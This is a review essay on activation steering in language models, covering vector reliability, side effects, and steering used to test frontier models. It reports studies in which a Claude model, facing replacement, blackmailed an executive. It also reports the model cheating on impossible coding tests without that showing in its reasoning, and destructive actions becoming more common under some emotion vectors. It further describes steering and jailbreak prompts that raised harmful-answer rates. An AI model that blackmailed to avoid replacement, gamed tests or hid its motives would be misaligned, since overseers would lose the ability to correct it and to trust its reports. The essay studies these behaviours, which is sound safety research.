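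The same datasets tended to be easy or difficult to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, though they tested only two models and one way of computing vectors. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared five methods in three models on 17 safety datasets, and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. A developer can use earlier results to guess which behaviours will be difficult to steer, but still has to test each vector in the model where it will be used.

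### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute a vector. They tested 36 datasets from the same collection on the same Llama 2 model. At a strength of 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst.

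They first checked whether different source texts would help, trying seven kinds that varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven moved answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. Yet vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors with a similarity of 0.07 are nearly at right angles, so a behaviour may not have a single direction that every good method would find. Ye and colleagues later found large differences between source texts when models wrote free-form answers, so the choice of source text may matter less for multiple-choice questions.

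With only 5 to 30 examples, the steering vector depended heavily on which ones were chosen, but vectors averaged from different samples of 200 to 500 had a cosine similarity above 0.99. More examples of the same kind therefore wouldn't have helped much, and noise in the vector can't explain why a third of inputs move the wrong way.

Two measurements did predict which behaviours would steer well. The first, directional agreement, is the cosine similarity between v and the difference within each training pair. In the earlier example, v is (2,1) and the differences are (1,0), (4,−1) and (1,4). Their similarities to v are 0.89, 0.76 and 0.65, so all three point roughly the same way as v. Agreement was high in the six most steerable datasets, but in the six least steerable ones the differences were much more scattered, and some were at right angles to v.

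Separability measures how far apart the positive and negative activations are along v, compared with how spread out each group is. A common measure is the discriminability index:

d′ = (positive mean − negative mean) / √(average of the two variances)

For the example points, the dot products with v are 5, 9 and 10 for the positive texts and 3, 2 and 4 for the negative ones. The means are 8 and 3, and the variances are 7 and 1, which average 4. So d′ = (8 − 3)/√4 = 2.5. In the datasets where steering worked well, the two groups were tightly clustered and fully separate, while in the others they overlapped.

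Higher values of either measurement were associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. A developer can calculate both with little compute from the recorded activations, before generating any steered text, so they are useful for rejecting a poor vector early. However, they describe a whole dataset and don't identify the inputs on which a good vector will fail. They also tend to rise and fall together, so passing both checks adds little evidence beyond passing one.

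Separability (d′) also has to be measured along the steering vector, v. In *AxBench*, a probe found directions that separated examples almost perfectly but barely steered the model. A high d′ along v suggests that the behaviour is suitable for difference-in-means steering, but other directions with a high d′ may not steer the model.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis released more widely in February 2026, reports the same two relationships in more detail. It uses the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent replication. Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The scattered differences would fit that explanation, but they would also appear if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own good direction. Splitting a difficult dataset into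 narrower ones and computing a vector for each would help distinguish the two explanations.

Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes an explanation for why the same vector works on one input and fails on another. In this proposal, a concept has a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it, and only some sectors of the plane are sensitive to steering. If this is right, v alone doesn't contain enough information to predict whether steering will fail on a particular input.

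### Behaviours that respond and tasks that don't

Refusal is unusually easy to shift with a single direction. The evidence that steering works is also fairly good for broad traits, moods and tones, but not for exact wording. Constant vectors computed from examples are least effective when the right answer depends on the facts of each question.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tested their method, PAS, on 18 tasks that cover part of this range. PAS turns any dataset with an answer key into steering vectors, so nobody has to write contrasting prompts. One version first finds the questions that the model gets wrong. If the model is asked for the capital of France and answers "London", the positive text is the question followed by "Paris", and the negative text is the question followed by "London". PAS then computes a DiffMean vector from the positive and negative texts,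 and uses separate questions to choose the layer and steering strength.

The researchers ran each task 15 times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Nous-Hermes-2 and a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. PAS significantly improved average accuracy on all fifteen behaviour tasks. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The last column shows the additional gain when the prompt already contained ten worked examples, taken from questions the model had got wrong. It is a range because they tested three versions of PAS.

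| Domain | Gain from PAS | Gain from PAS on top of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (10 tasks) | 10.1 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Morality (3 tasks) | 5.2 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Alignment (2 tasks) | 34.8 | 16.1 to 18.1 |

PAS alone was not consistently better than the worked examples alone, so the results support adding PAS to a prompt more than replacing the prompt with it.

Cui and Chen also compared PAS with SFT on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. SFT alone raised accuracy by 9 points on average, and PAS alone raised it by 22. PAS added 27 points to models already trained with SFT. This is encouraging for combining the methods, but it is only one benchmark, and a different training setup might have given SFT a larger gain. Steering noticeably reduced general knowledge only on the two alignment tasks, TruthfulQA and sycophancy.

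The other three tasks tested knowledge and reasoning, using school science questions and problems from the US law school admission test. PAS improved all three for the DeepSeek model, but its effects on the other two models were negligible or inconsistent. A model that keeps choosing stereotyped answers makes a similar mistake each time, so the differences between its right and wrong answers may share a direction. But the difference between "Paris" and "London" has little in common with a correction to a physics question, so averaging the two leaves little that would help with either.

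This limit applies more to extracted vectors than to steering in general. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning greatly improved math accuracy.

The PAS results are average accuracies, so they don't show how often steering turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If accuracy rises by 10 points, steering may have corrected 10% of the answers and made none wrong, or corrected 25% and made 15% wrong. This difference could determine whether steering is worth using in an application where a new error does more harm than an old one.

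### The 512 concepts of the *Science* study

The broadest positive result comes from a study that Mikhail Belkin, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and others published in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers identified and influenced 512 concepts in large open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. Finding and steering towards a concept needed less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples. The researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer, but couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

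Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the work, explain how the method finds a direction. At each layer, they train a non-linear classifier f to predict from an activation whether the concept is present. For each training example, they then calculate the gradient ∇f(h), the direction in which a small change to h would raise the prediction most. They combine the gradients in a matrix:

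M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The procedure uses M to make the classifier more sensitive to the directions that mattered most, retrains it, and repeats. The steering vector is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction to which the classifier's predictions are most sensitive on average. Although the classifier is non-linear, the edit simply adds one constant vector per layer.

Beaglehole and colleagues also added vectors for different concepts together. One combination produced dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

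#### How much depends on the token

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, re-examined the same 512 concepts and called existing steering methods "remarkably brittle". The concepts are fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. To compute a vector, they asked the model for its thoughts on 400 short statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half the prompts began with an instruction to take on the concept, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

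Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* method took activations from the closing marker. The table shows the percentage of concepts that Llama-3.1-8B could be steered towards with each choice. The last column averages the five classes.

| Token used | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
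|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Every row used the same prompts, model and algorithm. A researcher would conclude that most fears can be steered if they took activations from the opening marker, but that most can't if they used the closing marker. No fixed choice of where to take activations was best for every class.

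The last row uses whichever token at each layer attends most to the instruction at the start of the prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues then made two more changes. They trained the classifier to predict how much the token attended to the instruction, instead of only whether the instruction was there, because the same instruction can affect some prompts more than others. They also steered only at layers where that attention was significantly high. With all three changes, they successfully steered about 95% of the concepts.

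#### Weighing the positive and negative results

The jump from 49.3% to 95% weakens some of the negative evidence. When a vector fails, the model may still have a usable direction that the researcher would have found by choosing a different token or layer. The jump also complicates the claim that larger models are easier to steer, because a fixed procedure may suit some models better than others. A fair comparison would tune the procedure for each model.

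But the success rates are percentages of concepts, while Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues counted inputs. A developer who can steer towards 95% of concepts still doesn't know how many individual answers will move the wrong way.

The tests also differ in how many outputs count as success. A model steered to fear marriage can express that fear in many ways, but on a multiple-choice question steering has to favour one particular token, which changes from question to question. The 512-concept experiments also used newer models than Llama 2 and edited many layers instead of one. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Current methods can make a model adopt a wide range of moods and characters, but there is much less evidence that they can reliably control individual decisions. Running the improved method on the multiple-choice datasets and counting the anti-steerable inputs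 would show how many of the old failures were due to poor vectors.

### Hewitt's experiments and the linear representation hypothesis

In November 2026, Hewitt tested two ideas that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis, which he quotes from a 2024 research update by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" means that a larger multiple of a direction represents more of the same feature. "Composition as addition" means that the model represents two features together as the sum of their vectors.

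His single vector steers the model to four different tasks, each at its own strength. This is evidence that scaling a vector does more than change the intensity of its effect. If it changed only intensity, strengthening an edit towards negative sentiment would make a text about, say, a weekly visit to the corner shop more negative until it stopped making sense. He also has a pair of vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which is evidence against the idea that adding vectors combines their effects. The training objective rewarded example responses while penalising changes to the model's other probabilities, much like the KL penalty in RLHF.

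#### What defenders can answer

A perfectly linear network could produce the result about sums. Suppose c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the true directions for three tasks, and training finds these vectors:

v₁ = c₁ − c₂ + ½c₃

v₂ = c₂ − c₁ + ½c₃

v₁ + v₂ = c₃

Suppose v₁ and v₂ each contain half of c₃, which is too weak at that strength to affect the text noticeably. Then v₁ steers towards task 1 and v₂ towards task 2. When the two are added, everything except c₃ cancels, and the model does task 3. Every step is consistent with composition as addition, because v₁ can produce task 1 while also containing half of c₃.

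The vector with four strengths is harder to explain this way. In the simplified last-layer model, each token's score changes linearly with α, but the highest-scoring token can still change as α rises. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, −2 + 2α and −8 + 4α.

| Strength | Ordinary response | Response A | Response B | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0 | −2 | −8 | Ordinary |
| α = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | A |
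| α = 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 | B |

One vector therefore produces different responses at different strengths, even though every score is linear, but only because the responses exclude one another. Some properties don't; text can be both negative and very short, for example. If each of these properties had its own direction and v contained some of both, a stronger edit should produce text that was negative and short. The linear account would not easily explain why the negativity disappeared. The strength of this experiment's evidence therefore depends on how much the four tasks compete with each other.

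Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can also make the weaker claim that some directions are linear. Hewitt's results don't rule this out, and he accepts that it may be true, but he objects to relying on linearity in interpretability and safety work. Tan and colleagues make a related distinction between local and global linearity. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so a vector can work well at modest strengths on familiar prompts even if the network is far from linear overall. The linear representation hypothesis requires the same direction to work much more widely. Someone who defends it only within the range already tested can't use it to predict the effects of new strengths, prompts or combinations.

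In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should recover the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors may work without encoding the concepts in any simple way, or the autoencoder's features or their labels may be poor, which Jørgensen and Hansen had already shown to be a problem with some of the same concepts.

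However, adding extracted vectors often does what researchers expect, as in the successful combinations of style and dishonesty. Hewitt's vectors may be unusual because he trained them to behave strangely, but that can't explain the anti-steerable inputs, where ordinary difference-in-means vectors failed at normal strengths. In the worst datasets, about half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

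## Unintended effects on quality, knowledge and safety behaviour

A steering vector that works as intended can also change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. Tests of the target behaviour alone won't detect these off-target effects. Off-target effects are a separate problem from anti-steerable inputs, where steering moves the target behaviour in the wrong direction.

### Why one vector affects several behaviours

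Directions for different concepts overlap. Each GPT-2-XL activation has 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other. If the model represents more concepts than that as directions, some of those directions must overlap.

Suppose a model refuses a request when the dot product of its activation with a refusal direction, r = (−0.6, 0.8), is above 1.2. A developer adds v = (2,1) to make replies more cheerful. This changes the dot product by

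α(v · r) = α(−1.2 + 0.8) = −0.4α

| Steering strength | Activation | Dot product with r | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | (1,3) | 1.8 | Yes |
| α = 1 | (3,4) | 1.4 | Yes |
| α = 2 | (5,5) | 1.0 | No |

The cosine similarity between v and r is only −0.18, so they are nearly perpendicular, but at α = 2 the overlap still stops the refusal. If a jailbreak prompt had already lowered the dot product from 1.8 to 1.5, α = 1 would have been enough.

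Even without overlap, large edits cause problems because training fitted the later layers to the activations that earlier layers normally produce. Adding 10v to (1,3) gives (21,13), which is about eight times as long. Most transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them, so adding a very large v also shrinks the contribution of the original activation. For example, (1,3) and (3,1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but adding 10v turns them into (21,13) and (23,11), with a similarity of 0.99. The later layers then receive almost the same input for two quite different texts.

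### Early results from Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured both kinds of damage in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers steered with each of 29 SAE features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general and biomedical knowledge stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

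Off-target effects appeared even within that range. As the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration itself increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

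Strengthening a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. All the tests were multiple-choice, and the results were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied a much broader set of 67 behaviours, from explaining code in depth to detecting harmful intent, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, 47 to 52 of these vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The researchers applied each working vector to 96 prompts at five strengths, all below the point where the text broke down. Another language model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67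 behaviours.

Between a third and a half of each vector's possible side effects, or about 22 to 33, were statistically significant. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths tested. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects aren't just the result of disturbing the network.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors made answers either more elaborate or terser. Vectors that increased initiative, for example, also tended to increase explanation and reduce concision. Answer length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the pattern wasn't only due to length. Removing this pattern from the data left roughly half of the significant effects largely unchanged.

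Side effects between two behaviours were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

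The direction that steers a behaviour can differ from the direction that detects it, and this difference is enough to produce this asymmetry. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probes that detect them are (1, −0.3) and (0.4, 1). Steering towards A raises the score for B by 0.4, while steering towards B lowers the score for A by 0.3, even though the two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of zero.

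Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects before steering:

predicted effect of vector i on behaviour j = (Wvᵢ) · pⱼ

Here pⱼ is a probe for behaviour j at a later layer, and W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at the probe's layer. Both come from ordinary, unsteered text. For the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting the size of effects than a simple ranking of behaviours by how sensitive they tend to be to steering. A developer could use the forecast to decide which side effects to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

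Steering can have large side effects on behaviours that matter to safety. *SteeringSafety* steered three models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on the other safety topics it covers. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76%. Removing the refusal direction reduced performance on moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, so a side effect measured in one model may not go in the same direction in another.

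An average score can hide this sort of damage. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that internal activity associated with neighbouring behaviours, such as overclaiming and speculation, distinguished cases where steering helped from cases where it did harm, with an AUROC of 0.72 (0.5 would be guessing).

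### Vectors for harmless aims can weaken refusal

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might plausibly use in a product. The first made the model more compliant. They computed it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a helpful answer and the start of a refusal. The second made the model answer in JSON, a data format that software can read. They computed it from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

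Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. The reductions were smaller in the Llama models, which seldom refused such requests even without steering. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The share of harmful answers rose from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3 with the compliance vector, and from 0% to 11.5% for Llama-2 with the JSON vector. Steering also raised the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack on Llama-2 from 77% to 88.75% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the compliance vector.

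The compliance result is not very surprising, because the vector is the refusal direction with its sign reversed, and the software added it to every request. The JSON result is more worrying, since nothing in the data used to compute that vector concerned refusal, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On another set of harmful prompts, JSON steering lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 85% to 70% when scored by one automated judge, and from 90% to 85% when scored by another. The gap between judges was even larger for unsteered Llama-3, whose refusal rate was 25% under one and 86% under the other. Under both judges, every model refused less after steering.

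Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens at the start of the answer. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most for the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to help. If the opening is cooperative, the rest of the answer tends to be too. JSON steering could have this effect because it makes the answer open with a bracket instead of a refusal.

#### Six models of different sizes

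*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, on six models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. It measured how often the steered models answered harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak prompts. The table gives the average absolute change in this rate, in percentage points, across all traits and strengths.

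| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak prompt A | Jailbreak prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Individual vectors had much larger effects, ranging from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible. Within the Qwen family, the table supports this for jailbreak prompts, although the 14-billion-parameter model changed more than the 32-billion-parameter model under prompt A. The table shows no trend with size for plain requests. A developer who tested a steered model only on plain requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

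A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made harmful answers more common, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less common. Vectors that reduced harmful answers could also make the model less useful. One, which steered towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models.

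Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects much better. Under jailbreak prompt A, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to that direction and its effect on harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed more towards refusal thus tended to make harmful answers rarer. The smallest Qwen model showed this relationship only in the other two conditions.

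Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal in their three models. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results. One used nine vectors per model and clearly harmful requests, while the other used about 50 vectors and a mix of ordinary, ambiguous and borderline requests. They also computed the vectors from different kinds of text. Until someone runs both tests on the same vectors, low similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

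Li and colleagues also report that general knowledge was almost unchanged, which would mean that the safety effects don't come from overall damage, but their figures are less clear. Steering lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 59.6% to as little as 51.1% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 46.1% to as much as 58.4%. The same Qwen model scored about 70% after fine-tuning in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, and unsteered Gemma scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The scores probably depended partly on whether the models answered in the expected format.

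### Reducing the damage

If a vector overlaps with the refusal direction, a developer can subtract the overlap before using it. In the earlier example, this gives

v′ = v − (v · r)r = (2,1) + 0.4(−0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, 1.32)

The dot product of v′ with r is zero, so adding v′ at any strength leaves the refusal score unchanged. Removing the refusal component helps much less in real models. When Li and colleagues removed it from their vectors, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

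Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the component the developer removed. If either is true, the strong correlations overstate how much of the damage a single direction causes.

Changing the examples worked better in a small test. Xiong and colleagues computed a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. They tested it only on Llama-3.

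| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No steering | Compliance vector | Mixed-example vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Gives harmful answers | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Gives harmful answers under attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The new vector removed most of the added risk. It's less clear how much of the benefit it kept, because the test of harmless requests had only 100 prompts, so the difference between 2% and 1% is one refusal. Gemma would have been a better test, since it refused 18 of those prompts before steering.

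#### Choosing a less damaging edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the steering vector but change how the software applies it. For an original activation h and an edited one x, they define the damage as

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. It penalizes changes more along directions in which activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model relies more on them. COAST looks for the least damaging x that has the same length as h and reaches a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector.

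A simplified example without the length requirement shows how this can help. Suppose the penalty for changing the first number by a and the second by b is 9a² + b². Adding v = (2,1) gives a penalty of 9×4 + 1 = 37. Adding (1,3) gives a penalty of only 9 + 9 = 18, although both vectors have a dot product of 5 with v. Adding (1,3) moves the activation further, but mostly changes the number with the smaller penalty.

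The experiments steered four models to stop refusing harmful requests, then measured accuracy on six small benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the same level of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition. COAST slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%.

Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the activation's length, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a simpler method. Slerp, which the researchers also tested, rotates h towards the steering vector without changing h's length and doesn't use Σ. Averaged over strengths, COAST's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of Slerp's in all four models. Its steering success was about 2 points higher in one model, up to half a point higher in two, and slightly lower in the fourth.

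In one Qwen model, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy on each benchmark. But they produced the data points by varying steering strength, and stronger steering both raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the measure can be used to identify the safer of two equally strong edits. The experiments also weakened refusal on purpose, so they don't show whether COAST would protect refusal when steering has a different aim.

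Developers can also limit damage by steering less often. Conditional steering and activation capping leave many activations unchanged, but the edits they do make can still have side effects.

### Side effects of the alternatives

Fine-tuning has similar problems, because every task uses the same weights. Training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. It can also make a model less safe, even when the training data is harmless. Xiong and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and others, who found this effect in aligned models fine-tuned on common datasets. *SteeringSafety* cites further studies in which training on data unrelated to safety increased toxicity or reduced fairness.

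*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* measured how much the training data matters. The researchers fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers on HarmBench.

| Model | Training examples | No steering | Preventative steering, strength 3 |
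|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Training on hallucination examples instead of sycophancy examples raised the rate of harmful answers by 43 to 53 percentage points. Preventative steering removed much of the harm caused by the hallucination examples, even though the models still hallucinated in at least 70% of tests. The developer would have had no reason to expect this helpful side effect.

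For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. With steering, Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench rate was unchanged, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so a test of general knowledge would have missed all of these effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

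Preference training also has side effects. *SteeringSafety* cites evidence that RLHF can make models more sycophantic, amplify political bias and make answers less truthful. DPO rewards a higher ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, even if both probabilities fall. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 10% to 5% and the rejected answer's from 10% to 1%. The ratio rises from 1 to 5, but the probability of all other answers rises from 80% to 94%. Xiong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Razin and others in which some of the lost probability went to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less safe.

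A developer can read everything a prompt adds, but its effects are still hard to predict because models are sensitive to phrasing and the order of examples. An instruction can also affect topics it doesn't mention. In preliminary tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that prompts and feature steering were about equally specific in their effects on questions about abortion and immigration. So some off-target effects may come from how the model relates the topics, whichever method the developer uses.

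Anthropic's test is a rare comparison of side effects on the same model, and it covered only two topics. The preventative steering study included no safety tests of models steered during generation, so their safety can't be compared with that of the fine-tuned models. The evidence on RLHF comes from separate studies with different models and measurements, so it can't show whether steering or RLHF does more damage. A fair test would adjust a prompt, a steering vector and a trained model until each changed the target behaviour by the same amount, then score all three on a broad set of behaviours, such as the 67 used by Ong and colleagues.

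## Steering as a test of frontier models, and whether models notice it

Off-target effects matter less when a developer steers a model only to study it, because no customer receives the steered answers. Anthropic steers its most capable (frontier) models this way to test them. A probe may show that a direction is active whenever a model misbehaves, but the direction could be a by-product of whatever causes the misbehaviour. To find out whether the direction itself has an effect, researchers add or subtract it and keep everything else the same. If the misbehaviour becomes more or less common, activity along that direction can influence it.

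### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) applied this test to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average across all the emotions. The researchers then removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and is driven by internal representations of that emotion. They stress that such behaviour doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

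The researchers first checked whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Vectors such as "blissful" were more active on activities the model preferred, and ones such as "hostile" were more active on those it avoided. Adding "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effects predicted from the vectors' activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects of steering. These vectors can therefore be used for both detection and steering, unlike the *AxBench* probes.

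#### Blackmail and cheating

The next test was a honeypot, a scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive. The steering strength is a fraction of the average activation's length, so 0.05 is a fairly small edit.

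| Steering, strength 0.05 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Edits of the same size and opposite sign had opposite effects, which we would not expect if steering had only disrupted the network. This is good evidence that these representations can cause blackmail in this scenario. The results don't measure how often the released model would commit blackmail, because Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot. The final one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never committed blackmail in it. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on its original blackmail tests.

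With the "angry" vector, the blackmail rate peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage and so didn't count as blackmail. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate could mistake the drop for an improvement. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

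The same vectors affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. Increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Steering towards "calm" over the same range lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated 30% of the time without steering and every time with "desperate" at 0.05. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the cause.

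Adding "calm" to a deployed model as a safety measure, as these results might suggest, could cause other problems. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common, while "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect. The Mythos Preview results come from a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings by hugobowne, *Section 4b*, so they are weaker evidence than the Sonnet 4.5 paper. If the summary is accurate, a developer would have to test an emotion vector separately for each model and type of harm.

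### Steering against evaluation awareness

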